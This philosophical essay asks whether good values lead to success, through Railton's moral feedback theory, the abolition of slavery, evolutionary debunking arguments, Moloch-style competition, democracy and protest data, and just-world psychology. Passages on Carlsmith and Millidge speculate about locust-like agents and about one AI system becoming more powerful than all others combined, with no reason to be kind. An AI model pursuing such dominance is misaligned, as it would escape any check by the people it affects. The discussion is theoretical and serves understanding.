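Archelaus could drown a child without being punished because the child had no army or powerful friends. A ruling class that neglects thousands of people for generations takes a bigger risk, because some of them may eventually get weapons, find allies or dare to strike. Societies also compete with one another, so a society that treats its members badly might lose to one that treats them well, even if nobody punishes the individuals responsible. Although many wrongdoers die rich, history may therefore favour good values in the long run.

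### Discontent as feedback

Peter Railton develops a version of this idea as part of his naturalist realism. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) starts with how people learn what is good for them. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad, drinks the milk he craves, and feels worse. Later he happens to drink several bottles of 7-Up and recovers. After a few more similar trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, although he may never work out why they help. His wants have moved closer to his interests because acting against his interests felt bad.

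Railton thinks that something similar happens to societies. He defines what is right as what would be rational from a social point of view, meaning what would best serve the interests of everyone affected if each person's interests counted equally and people had full and vivid information. Whether a practice is right is then a natural fact about people and their circumstances. The feedback works roughly as follows:

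1. A society gives too little weight to the interests of some group.
2. The group's unmet interests create a potential for unrest.
3. The unrest breaks out if circumstances allow it, for example when the group gains resources, when repression weakens, or when people stop believing that change is impossible.
4. The group and its allies press the rest of society to take its interests into account.
5. If they succeed, the society's norms come closer to what is right.

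This can begin even if everyone thinks the society is just. Neglected people may work badly and ignore their superiors, and their discontent may later help explain why they come to think the society unjust. So for Railton, moral facts can have effects before anyone has the corresponding moral beliefs.

He mentions three historical patterns that fit the theory. Moral concern has spread from the tribe to the nation and then, at least in principle, to the whole species. People increasingly justify moral rules by their effects on human interests rather than by divine command or codes of honour. Societies reached decent norms earliest on matters where nearly everyone can harm others and nearly everyone gains from restraint, such as assault, theft and promise-breaking, and took much longer to reach them on slavery, caste and the position of women.

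The last pattern is the most useful evidence, because if people simply grew wiser, we wouldn't expect them to condemn theft thousands of years before they condemned slavery. But it also counts against the success claim, because it means that feedback is weakest where power is most unequal, which is where people can do the worst things to one another.

Railton doesn't expect steady progress. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World, one of the most brutal arrangements in history, appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years. He predicts at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can organise, and he thinks some conditions would produce the opposite trend. Children and future generations can't organise, so they depend on other people who identify with them. Railton also notes that long-suffering groups often rebel only when someone takes away a customary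 entitlement. If so, a lord who has always taken half the harvest may be safer from revolt than one who raises his share from a fifth to a quarter.

An unjust arrangement can also be unstable and still be worth the risk to the people who profit from it. Suppose the planters on an island face a 2% chance each year of a revolt that would ruin them. Over 200 years, the chance of at least one revolt is about 98%. But a planter who owns his estate for thirty years has about a 55% chance of never seeing one. Railton himself allows that unjust societies may extract more labour from some groups at less cost, and may do well economically under some conditions.

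Railton doesn't accept the success claim for individuals. He thinks a person can be morally obliged to do something that would serve none of their goals. He also doubts that morality would seem more important to us if it were proven to help even people with thoroughly repugnant goals. He would rather change social arrangements so that doing right pays more often. Such changes would make the weak version of the success claim more accurate, but reformers would have to bring them about and maintain them.

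### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, applies a similar idea to slavery, arguing that its injustice helped to end it. According to Blake's (2012) review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen argues that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity", and that this conflict also made slavery hard to preserve. Slaves resisted, which was expensive for their owners, and other people came to oppose slavery on moral grounds.

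One objection is that the suffering and the resistance already explain why slavery ended. Adding that slavery was unjust doesn't seem to explain anything more. In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, Leiter (2007) argues more generally that nothing justifies including moral facts in the best account of what causes our experience.

Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the philosophers Leiter criticises, suggests a reply. As Peped's *Summary* of his argument explains, moral facts can't change unless some other facts change too. If slavery had been less bad, there would have been less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. So the movement's growth did depend on how bad slavery was.

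But this kind of dependence doesn't prove causation. Smoke doesn't burn down rooms, but if a house fire had produced less smoke, it would probably have destroyed fewer rooms, because the fire would have been smaller.

A naturalist can answer that slavery's injustice consists in facts such as suffering and domination, rather than being a separate effect of them. Railton compares moral facts with chemical valence, the capacity of an atom to combine with others. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms, but chemists are still right to say that valence explains why some compounds form and others don't. If injustice consists in the facts that made slaves resist, then it caused their resistance.

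Leiter's challenge then becomes a question about which description explains best. Valence is useful because it groups atoms that behave alike, and injustice is much worse at grouping societies that behave alike. Mistreating infants, or people too scattered to fight back, is unjust but may never cause unrest. People also rebel to protect unjust privileges, as the slaveholders of the American South did in 1861. The non-moral description "a group with the power to resist thinks that it has something to lose" covers both the slave revolts and the slaveholders' revolt.

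This dispute matters more to moral realism than to the success claim. A planter whose slaves burn down his mill has failed to protect his property, whether they revolted because slavery was unjust or only because they suffered. The success claim depends more on how reliably slavery failed, when it failed, and whom its failure harmed.

Sturgeon thinks the badness of slavery explains when and where opposition to it arose. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he asks why vigorous and widespread opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, although slavery was very old. He also asks why it arose mainly in Britain, France and the English- and French-speaking parts of North America, although slavery existed throughout the New World. He proposes that slavery under the British and French was worse than both earlier slavery and slavery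 in Latin America.

The historian Christopher Brown gives more weight to politics. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, he describes how a group formed in the late 1780s to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade. He thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath made this movement possible. Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery in the 1770s, which turned it into a political issue. Slaves in Jamaica had as much to complain about in 1750 as in 1790, but far fewer people in London had a reason to listen in 1750. Slavery's cruelty may have been necessary for the movement, but it can't explain on its own why the movement began when it did.

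Many slaveholders also did well to the end. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and gave the slaves nothing. Blake points out that after federal troops left the American South, white Southerners brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant, under the system of segregation known as Jim Crow. He also thinks people are very good at explaining injustice away. For example, he considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many of the people who are worse off because of it support it. He concludes that we can infer almost nothing about how long an institution will last from the fact that it is unjust.

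### Useful beliefs and true ones

Natural selection and cultural competition have been shaping people's values since long before plantations existed. If they favoured people with true moral beliefs, agents with the right values would have had an advantage for most of human history.

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend a moderate version of this claim. *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* (Bloomfield 2023) cites their argument that moral facts are at least partly facts about social cooperation. Suppose a band of hunters believes a successful hunter ought to share his meat. Every hunter has bad weeks, so sharing feeds them all more reliably than hoarding would. On Sterelny and Fraser's view, the belief is at least roughly true because it belongs to a set of norms that makes cooperation work well. The belief helps the band survive for the same reason, so no mysterious force is needed to connect its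 truth with its success.

Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that selection would have favoured useful values whether or not they were true. If selection shaped people's values without regard to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values were mostly correct. Realists could say instead that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, but that is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation. People who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants than people who didn't. This explains why the feeling is so common without assuming that people really ought to feed their children.

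The comparison with eyesight illustrates her point. We can't explain why it was useful for our ancestors to believe there was a cliff in front of them without mentioning the cliff. But we can explain why it was useful for them to value their children by mentioning only the children who survived, without appealing to any objective fact about value.

Sterelny and Fraser can reply that a mistake about cooperation can be harmful, much like a mistake about where a cliff is. A band that thinks it can prosper without punishing cheats is wrong about how people behave, and it may fall apart as a result. Street's argument is much stronger against non-naturalists, whose moral facts have no effects that selection could act on. Her answer to naturalists is that people have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and they rely on values that selection has already shaped when they do. It would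 therefore not be surprising if creatures that evolved to cooperate found it obvious that morality is about cooperation.

The success claim also needs selection to penalise bad values, and the example of the hunters gives less support for this. The same band might believe that people from the next valley don't count. If the band is strong enough to drive them out, this belief will bring it more land and more surviving children, just as the belief about meat does. A realist could count both beliefs as true because both help the band succeed, but most people wouldn't recognise the result as morality. The alternative is to count only the belief about meat as true and admit that selection sometimes rewards false beliefs too.

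Bloomfield links value to fitness more directly, defining human flourishing in terms derived from fitness. He treats fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, which can differ from what actually happens. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the dead twin was just as fit as the survivor. This distinction helps defenders of the weak version of the success claim, since a decent person who dies young may have been unlucky. But Bloomfield also accepts Philippa Foot's point that people can flourish while choosing to have no children. Selection doesn't favour that choice however well it suits them, so even on his account flourishing can differ from what selection favours.

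### When growth is all that counts

Some writers think that competition selects against good values. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known statement of this worry. He describes situations where competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they care about. If everyone in a fishing village rests on Sundays and one family starts to fish that day, it can sell more and buy a second boat. The other families then have to do the same or sell up. In the end everybody fishes seven days a week, and no family is ahead of the rest.

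The worry is greatest in Malthusian conditions, in which a population grows until its members have barely enough to survive. Alexander argues that any value that doesn't help its holders survive and multiply will eventually disappear, because those who hold it will lose to those who don't.

Even a tiny disadvantage can be decisive if it lasts long enough. Suppose two populations start the same size. One puts all its spare resources into growth and grows by 3.0% a year. The other spends a thirtieth of those resources on looking after people who will never work again, and so grows by 2.9%. After t years, the ratio of their sizes is (1.03/1.029)<sup>t</sup>.

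| Years | How many times larger the faster population is | Slower population's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 129 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | about 16,500 | 0.006% |

For the first century, the kinder population hardly notices its disadvantage. After 10,000 years, that population is a negligible share of the total, although it is no poorer per head than before and nobody has attacked it.

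The example leaves out limits to growth. A single couple whose descendants increased by 3% a year for 10,000 years would have about 10<sup>128</sup> of them, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But limits don't remove the kinder population's problem. If the total stops growing and the rival population keeps the same relative advantage in competing for space, the ratio between the two changes just as quickly. Limits help only if each population can keep what it already has. For example, a small country with secure borders can spend heavily on hospitals without being displaced by faster-growing neighbours.

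The example also assumes that care for the weak contributes nothing to growth. People who know that their society will look after them may work more and be less likely to leave for a rival. The table shows how much slightly slower growth matters over time, but it gives no reason to think that good values slow growth on balance.

### Growing first and spending later

Good values could survive competition even if acting on them puts an agent at a disadvantage. A patient agent with good values can do whatever its most ruthless competitor does, and act on its values only once the competition is over. The kinder population could grow at 3.0% for 10,000 years and build its hospitals then. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer both want resources, so they can follow the same plan until they have them.

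This would keep good agents competitive, but forty generations of people who needed care in the first thousand years would go without it. The population would also have to remember why it was saving. After thousands of years in which ruthlessness was rewarded, its leaders might see no point in hospitals. And if the competition never ends, the population can never safely build hospitals, because it would start to fall behind again as soon as it built the first one.

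The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. In the fishing village, everyone would prefer to keep Sundays free, so an enforceable agreement would solve their problem. An agreement doesn't help when one competitor likes what the competition is doing to everyone else. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would rather make the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies, but the locusts would refuse because they want to burn them.

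Good agents can't copy the locusts without destroying the things they hoped to use later. Carlsmith lists several other cases in which they may be unable to copy a competitor:

- They refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and the competitor doesn't.
- The winning strategy itself involves suffering or tyranny, which is a cost to them and not to the competitor.
- They have to protect something fragile, such as human bodies.
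- They spend resources on making sure that their descendants share their values, and the competitor doesn't care what its descendants want.
- The competitor's values are easier to persuade people of.
- The competitor doesn't stop to think, and gains time even though it makes mistakes by its own standards.

A value system that forbids some methods leaves its followers with fewer options, so they can do better than agents who ignore it only if the forbidden methods were bad options or if obedience brings other benefits, such as trust. A morality that permits any method as long as the results are good enough avoids this problem. But an agent who followed it might behave so much like its enemies for so long that other people would have no reason to hope it wins.

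Carlsmith admits that his argument lets him choose the competitor. It shows only that some possible value system would have an advantage over good ones, not that anyone has or will have such values. Bad values can also be a handicap. A sadistic general who stops to torture his prisoners loses time that another general would spend marching. The outcome also depends on how easily agents can defend what they hold. One commenter on the talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, in which case locusts would get only what nobody else had already claimed.

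His own proposal is to limit the competition, for instance by preventing anyone from creating locust-like agents. This also frightens him, because a power strong enough to enforce such a rule everywhere could become a tyranny or stop all further progress. If he is right that the best futures need such limits, good values don't win by themselves, and people who hold them have to limit the competition while they are still strong enough to do so.

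### Values that came from competition

In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge answers Alexander with the example of plankton. They are very diverse, even though they have lived for a very long time in Malthusian conditions, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition always led to one perfect competitor, there should by now be only one kind of plankton.

Millidge gives several reasons for this. An organism has limited energy, so the more it uses for armour, the less it has for speed. Each new species creates opportunities for others, such as parasites. And when one species becomes very common, anything that learns to eat it thrives and reduces its numbers. He compares this to weaker states allying against a conqueror.

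Millidge also points out that human values came out of this sort of competition. Affection and friendship helped people get support when they needed it. Anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy has a use in his account, because it makes people resist anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Societies then turned these feelings into ideals such as justice and charity, and taught them to children. So he thinks a world of many competing AI systems might develop values we would recognise.

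This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that competition must destroy every value except growth, but a weaker one to someone who asks whether competition favours good values. Variety does not guarantee goodness, since the ocean's variety includes parasites that eat their hosts alive. The same history that produced human friendship also produced cruelty to outsiders and love of domination, so a world of competitors with recognisably human values might contain plenty of people like Archelaus.

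Millidge also says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Many agents must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from working together, communicate well, and remember how others have treated them. They must also be unable to calculate everything. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out in advance exactly which thefts would succeed. An agent that could might still cooperate most of the time, but it wouldn't need the rule. Hume's sensible knave tries to live like this and often miscalculates, but a better calculator would make fewer mistakes.

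Some of these conditions may not hold among AI systems. Millidge mentions that one system might become far more powerful than the others, that systems might merge instead of trading, and that each might care about a single thing and so have little to offer its rivals. He also distinguishes between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. An agent in the second position, unlike one in the first, doesn't have to worry about alliances, so Millidge's argument gives it no reason to be kind.

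### Democracies and protest movements

These arguments all depend on how large the effects are, and researchers have tried to measure some of them in recent societies. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared each country with its own past, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides how they are governed. They also allowed for how each country's economy had been doing in the years before it changed, because countries tend to become democratic after a slump, and some of the growth that follows may just be recovery. As a check, they used waves of democratisation in a country's region to predict when it would become democratic.

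They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% after 25 years. This is equivalent to growing about 0.7 percentage points faster each year, seven times the difference between the two populations in the table. However, the estimated effect levels off, so it would not compound for thousands of years.

The economist Markus Eberhardt later dropped the assumption that democracy has the same effect on economic growth in every country, and found a smaller average effect. That average covers countries with very different histories. China grew faster than almost any democracy for three decades after 1980, so a dictator may reasonably think his country is an exception.

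Even the full 20% would support only a claim about societies. A dictator who wants to stay in power would fail at that goal if he gave up power, even if his country became richer as a result. Democracy is also an imperfect stand-in for justice, since a country can hold fair elections while mistreating people who can't vote. And fifty years is a short period. Macedon, with its murderous royal family, defeated democratic Athens and its allies in 338 BC. Carlsmith similarly thinks the last hundred years are too little evidence about which political systems would win in all the circumstances that might arise.

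In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argued that nonviolent campaigns did better mostly because they drew more participants. Many more people will join a strike than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

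This looks like evidence that more decent methods work better, but people choose their methods partly by what seems possible. If a government shoots every protester, its opponents may take up arms because peaceful protest is hopeless, and their failures will then count against violence. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for such differences, though it is hard to measure everything an opposition movement knows about its government. Critics have objected that many of the campaigns in the nonviolent group included riots. Peaceful methods can also serve bad causes, and many people think violence against a tyrant is sometimes right, so nonviolent and violent campaigns don't quite correspond to permitted and forbidden plans.

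Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, though violent campaigns had done even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to smaller crowds, too much reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes, and governments that have learned how to respond. Rulers as well as reformers can learn from the feedback Railton describes. A president who sees a general strike bring down a neighbouring government may treat workers better, or may arrest union leaders before they can call a strike.

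## The objection that this is belief in a just world

Long before anyone counted protest campaigns or compared growth rates, many people were sure that wrongdoers come to a bad end. Psychologists have studied the broader belief that people generally get what they deserve, which they call just-world belief. If people hold it because they find the alternative hard to bear, the success claim may seem plausible for the same reason, even if the arguments for it are weak.

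### The student and the electric shocks

The psychologist Melvin Lerner thought that people could hardly work towards anything if they believed that rewards came at random. So they need to believe that people get what they deserve, and seeing an innocent person suffer threatens that belief. Hafer and Bègue (2005), in *Experimental Research on Just-World Theory*, note that on Lerner's theory people can reduce the threat in several ways. For instance, they can help the victim or, if they can't, decide that she isn't a very good person.

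Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested this on 72 female psychology students. Small groups of them met another student, who was working for the researchers, and then watched her on a television monitor. She tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables, and when she made a mistake she seemed to get an electric shock and cried out in pain. The students were watching a ten-minute recording, and nobody had received any shocks. Anyone would make mistakes at first on such a task, so the observers had little reason to blame her for them.

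The observers then rated the victim on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. Lerner and Simmons subtracted each observer's earlier rating of herself, so a negative score means that the observer rated the victim lower than herself.

| What the observers believed | Number of observers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| They had voted for the victim to earn money in a second session, and she would | 14 | −5 |
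| They had seen a recording of someone who was now fine | 10 | −11 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −13 |
| They had voted on what would happen to her next, but didn't know the result | 11 | −25 |
| She would get more shocks in a second session | 14 | −26 |
| The experiment was over, and she had agreed to the shocks only so that they would get course credit | 9 | −34 |

Observers thought much less of a victim who faced more shocks than of one who would now earn money. They thought least of the victim who had suffered for their sake, although three psychologists who watched a rehearsal of her scene agreed that she seemed generous. Lerner and Simmons had predicted this because they considered a generous person's suffering especially unjust.

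The most direct comparison is less convincing. The victim who faced more shocks scored 13 points lower than the one whose ordeal was over, but with so few observers this difference could have been due to chance. The victim who would earn money had also stopped suffering, so she differed from the one facing more shocks in two ways.

Students who criticised the experiment in their written comments rated the victim an average of −5, while those who wrote something positive rated her −24. Lerner and Simmons took this as further support, reasoning that a student who had condemned the experiment no longer needed to condemn the victim. But more sympathetic students might have disliked the experiment and liked the victim without having any theory about justice.

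### Children, students and later experiments

Some people hold the belief more strongly than others. Rubin and Peplau (1975), in *Who Believes in a Just World?*, describe a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "By and large, people deserve what they get". Another statement is that evil men may hold power for a while, but good wins out in the general course of history. This second statement is close to the weak version of the success claim, applied to societies.

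Students with high scores attended religious services more often, trusted other people more, and were more likely to hold black people and women responsible for their inferior position in society. The last two correlations were 0.21 and 0.31 in one sample, so just-world belief accounted for between 4% and 10% of the variation in these attitudes. High scorers didn't always blame victims, though. When student nurses read about a woman injured by another driver who was at fault, high scorers thought better of her than low scorers did.

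The evidence about children is closer to the success claim. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children a story about a boy who disobeys his mother and later falls into a stream by accident. Rubin and Peplau report that 86% of the six-year-olds he interviewed believed that wrongdoing brings about its own punishment, compared with 34% of the 11- and 12-year-olds.

Rubin and Peplau expected the belief to keep declining as people saw more injustice, but their evidence from adults was mixed. In *Is It a Just World After All?*, Li, Guo and Luo (2025) analysed answers from 81,543 people in 57 societies and found that older adults believed in a just world more strongly than younger ones. People may need the belief more as they age, or experience may have taught them that the world is fairer than they thought. We can't tell from the survey which is true, because the older people also grew up in different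 times.

According to Dawtry, Callan and colleagues in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), researchers consistently replicated Lerner and Simmons's main finding in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but results since 1980 have been mixed, and a few studies even found that people thought better of the victim. In a combined analysis of 55 results, they found larger effects in experiments that confronted people with vivid and apparently real suffering. The older experiments were usually the vivid ones, so the effects of age and vividness were hard to separate. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, comparing, for example, video footage of a robbery with a written description of it, and again found that people thought less of the victim when the material had more emotional impact.

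How researchers ask about victims also matters. In *Derogating innocent victims*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues propose that people who know they shouldn't speak ill of a victim can still do so discreetly when asked to compare her with others. Social norms may have changed as well. In *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?*, Rawlings, Cook and colleagues (2024) think that the tendency to look down on victims is weakening and may be turning into admiration.

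Research by Jude Ash, then a doctoral student at Notre Dame, suggests a rival explanation, that people look down on victims partly to avoid unpleasant emotions (described in PsyPost, 2022). Someone who finds it painful to watch a person suffer may feel better if she cares less about that person, whatever she thinks about justice.

Just-world beliefs can also be useful. Kristin Laurin, Gráinne Fitzsimons and Aaron Kay reported in 2011 that students from poorer families were more determined to keep trying after a bad exam result if they thought society was fair. Members of ethnic minorities became more willing to invest in long-term goals when the researchers led them to think their country was becoming fairer. The researchers found no such effect among richer students or members of the ethnic majority, who may expect to do well whether or not society is fair.

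If believing that the world is fair makes people work harder, the belief can persist even if it is false. It can even become partly true, since a student who expects fair marks may study more and get better ones. But this shows that effort helps people succeed, and it helps a forger as much as anyone else.

### From the psychology to the success claim

The objection to the success claim can now be stated as an argument:

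1. People are disposed to believe that wrongdoing doesn't pay.
2. They would be disposed to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that people find the success claim plausible is weak evidence that it is true.

The claim's plausibility is weak evidence for it, and how weak depends on how much the truth affects what people find plausible. Suppose 80% of people would find the claim plausible if it were true, and 70% would if it were false. Someone who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true, and then learns that a randomly chosen person finds it plausible, should raise that probability to about 53%. If only 20% would find the claim plausible when it was false, the probability should rise to 80%.

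The experiments support the first premise less directly than they seem to. If Lerner and Simmons's observers were reasoning, they reasoned from a woman's suffering to her faults. The success claim goes the other way, from a person's wrongdoing to his failure. Somebody could think that all swindlers end up poor without thinking that all poor people are swindlers. Piaget's story and the questionnaire are better evidence for the first premise, but they also show that many people don't share the disposition.

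Some people may even be inclined to believe the opposite, that bad people succeed. A man who cheats on his taxes may like to think that everyone who got rich did the same, and someone who has just lost a job to a liar may find it easy to believe that liars always win.

The usual reply to the argument is that a belief's origin doesn't refute it. A mother may believe that her son is innocent of a burglary because she loves him, and he may still be innocent. This reply is correct, but the argument still undermines the belief as evidence. Once we know that the mother would believe this even if her son were guilty, her confidence is almost no evidence of what he did, and we need other evidence, such as where he was that night.

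A defender of the success claim can also look at what happens to wrongdoers. This makes the objection less damaging than Street's similar argument about evolution and moral beliefs. We can find out how many burglars get caught, for example, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether cruelty is really wrong without relying on the moral beliefs in question.

The objection does give us a reason to check this evidence carefully. People enjoy stories about ruined villains and repeat them, so the stories they remember are a biased sample. They may also see connections that aren't there. Anyone who hears that Archelaus murdered a child and was later killed by his courtiers will be tempted to think the murder led to his death, although the conspirators Aristotle describes had other grievances.

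### From Job's friends to deep atheism

The argument is much older than the psychological research on it. In the biblical Book of Job, God allows a righteous man to lose his children, his wealth and his health. Job's friend Bildad insists that God will not abandon an innocent man or support evildoers. The friends conclude that Job must have sinned, and they urge him to repent. Because they are certain that the world is just, they revise their opinion of Job, much as Lerner's observers did with the learner.

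Job answers that wicked people often grow old and powerful and die in comfort. He expects his friends to reply that God saves the punishment for the children of the wicked, and objects that a dead man no longer cares what happens to his family. This is a good answer to anyone who defends the success claim by pointing to the very long run. It works somewhat less well for a king like Archelaus, whose hopes for an orderly succession could still fail after his death. At the end of the book, God rebukes the friends but gives Job twice as many sheep as he had before, which is roughly the reward Bildad would have expected for a good man.

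Immanuel Kant didn't expect virtue to be rewarded in ordinary life. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he describes happiness as the condition of a person for whom everything goes as he wishes, which is close to success by that person's own standards. He argues that success in the world depends on how well people know the laws of nature and whether they have the power to use them, not on good intentions.

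Yet Kant thought reason requires us to aim at what he called the highest good, in which people are virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue. He argued that we can't sensibly aim at something impossible, and that the highest good is possible only if God exists and people live on after death. He called these assumptions postulates. He thought we have to make them in order to act as morality requires, but he didn't think anybody could prove them or confirm them by observation.

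Kant's argument therefore doesn't support the claim that wrongdoers fail during their lives. He introduces the postulates because experience doesn't show that virtue brings happiness. He probably doesn't need them, since people can work towards something they don't expect to achieve completely. A doctor can try to cure as many patients as possible without believing anyone will abolish disease.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this hope runs through much of Western philosophy. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he groups Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Hegel together because each believed in some way that the universe, history or human reason has a structure that makes sense of human hopes. He contrasts them with Sophocles and Thucydides, who describe people acting wisely or foolishly in a world they only partly understand and that doesn't necessarily suit their ethical aims.

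The Athenian general Nicias helped lead the expedition to Sicily in which Athens lost its fleet. He delayed the retreat because of an eclipse of the moon, and the Syracusans trapped his army and executed him in the same year that Archelaus became king. Thucydides writes that Nicias, who had tried all his life to be virtuous, deserved this less than any other Greek of the time. Thucydides doesn't look for a hidden fault to explain it, as Job's friends would have done.

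Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, attacks the same hope in his essay "Beyond the Reach of God" (2008). He invented its main thought experiment to break his own optimism. In John Conway's mathematical game, the Game of Life, each square on a grid is on or off, and simple rules about neighbouring squares determine its next state. Suppose a grid were large enough to contain creatures that could suffer. The rules would determine everything that happened to them, and no rule would stop the suffering when it became undeserved or too severe. Yudkowsky thinks our universe is like this. He also thinks many people who have stopped believing in God still expect something to keep events from going too badly.

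The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that anything guarantees wrongdoers will fail. But the same rules might also produce creatures that refuse to trade with thieves, so the weak version of the success claim could still be true.

Joe Carlsmith calls this outlook "deep atheism" in a 2024 essay. A deep atheist denies that God exists, as an ordinary atheist does, but also refuses to trust nature, or intelligence by itself, to produce good results. Distrust of nature is a reason to doubt that natural selection favours good values, and distrust of intelligence is a reason to doubt the conversion claim. Carlsmith sympathises with much of this, but he warns that people who trust nothing outside themselves may try to control everything. Deep atheism could also be a bias. Someone proud of facing harsh truths may dismiss the evidence that honesty often helps people succeed, because it seems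 too comforting.

### Three tests

A defender can answer the just-world objection by showing that the success claim doesn't rest on a feeling that justice must prevail. Three questions help to separate the two:

- *Is a mechanism stated?* "It will catch up with him" isn't a mechanism. "His partners will find out and stop lending him money" is.
- *Does it respond to what agents do, and not to what they deserve?* If neighbours wrongly suspect a shopkeeper of giving short weight, he loses customers just as a real cheat would. A cheat whom nobody suspects keeps his. Something that ruined only the guilty man would have to detect guilt in a way that neighbours can't.
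- *Does it say when wrongdoing will pay?* An ordinary cause works only under certain conditions, so anyone who understands it should be able to describe cases in which it won't work.

The table applies these questions to the five mechanisms that people have proposed.

| Mechanism | Stated? | Responds to what agents do? | Says when wrongdoing will pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nature of wanting | Only in part, since it assumes that injustice always harms the unjust | No, because injustice is supposed to do harm whatever its effects | No, because it never pays |
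| The nature of action | Yes for inconsistency, no for failure | Yes, it concerns the agent's own commitments | No, because inconsistency is compatible with any result |
| Knowledge | In part, since bad values may come with ignorance that spoils plans | Yes, errors spoil plans whoever makes them | In part: when the ignorance is narrow |
| Cooperation | Yes, people withdraw help or retaliate | Yes, though they respond to what they believe an agent did | Yes: when the wrong stays secret, or the victim is powerless and has no allies |
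| Selection among societies | Yes, through unrest, lost trade or slower growth | Yes, and it can ruin innocent members too | Yes: when victims can't organise, or the wrongdoer dies before the revolt |

Socrates's argument about wanting is the most vulnerable to this objection, but he doesn't expect good people to be rich or safe. In the *Gorgias* he predicts that if anyone takes him to court he will probably be put to death, and he thinks he will still be better off than his accusers. He avoids the simplest just-world belief by changing what counts as doing well.

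The theory that God punishes wrongdoers would fail the second test, since such a God responds to what people deserve. That needn't trouble someone with independent reasons to believe in this God, because the tests show only whether an argument depends on the idea that people get what they deserve, not whether it is right. A theory that passes may also be false. For example, the theory that burglars fail because guilt makes their hands shake passes all three tests, since it implies that burglars who feel no guilt will do well, but that doesn't show it is true.

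### Whether success shows that someone was right

People who think that right values lead to success may start to think that successful people must have the right values. This inference is valid on the strong version of the success claim, because if every forbidden plan fails, any plan that succeeds was permitted. Archelaus's success would then prove that his murders were permitted, and most people would rather give up the strong version than accept this.

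The weak version supports only a cautious guess. Suppose half of 100 plans are forbidden, and 30% of the forbidden plans and 50% of the permitted ones succeed. Then 15 of the 40 successful plans are forbidden, and 25 of the 60 failures are permitted. Anyone who took failure as a sign of wrongdoing would be unfair to 42% of the people who failed.

Philosophers usually discuss this inference in connection with Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who based his ethics on evolution. Bloomfield recalls that G.E. Moore accused Spencer in 1903 of treating "better" as though it meant "more evolved". Moore wasn't certain that Spencer meant this, because Spencer also wrote as though pleasure was what made life good. But Moore's objection applies to anyone who does mean it. "Survival of the fittest" means the survival of whatever is fittest to survive, which leaves open whether the survivors are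 any good. The biologist T.H. Huxley had already pointed out that if the climate became cold enough, the fittest living things might be lichens and microscopic organisms.

Bloomfield thinks that human goodness does depend on flourishing. He considers it very unlikely that gangsters flourish as well as just people do, but he accepts the awkward consequence that if the gangster's life turned out to be the best available, Al Capone and Bugsy Siegel should replace Socrates and the Buddha as moral examples. This is consistent, but it means that evidence of flourishing gangsters would count against our idea of goodness instead of showing that bad people can flourish.

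Bloomfield also discusses Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves even though he wrote that all men are created equal. He argues that Jefferson's hypocrisy harmed him, and that he would have had a better life if he had freed his slaves, sold his estate at Monticello and lived less luxuriously somewhere else. But Jefferson evidently wanted to keep Monticello, and did so until he died. He died deeply in debt, and his heirs then sold more than a hundred of the people he had enslaved. His financial failure might look like a punishment for owning slaves, but it did the most harm to people who had done nothing to cause it.

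People infer virtue from success even when they know the success came from luck. Rubin and Peplau describe an experiment by Lerner in which students who learned that another student had won a cash prize in a random draw tended to conclude that he had worked especially hard. They also mention newspaper articles that dwell on the good deeds of lottery winners, as if these helped explain the win.

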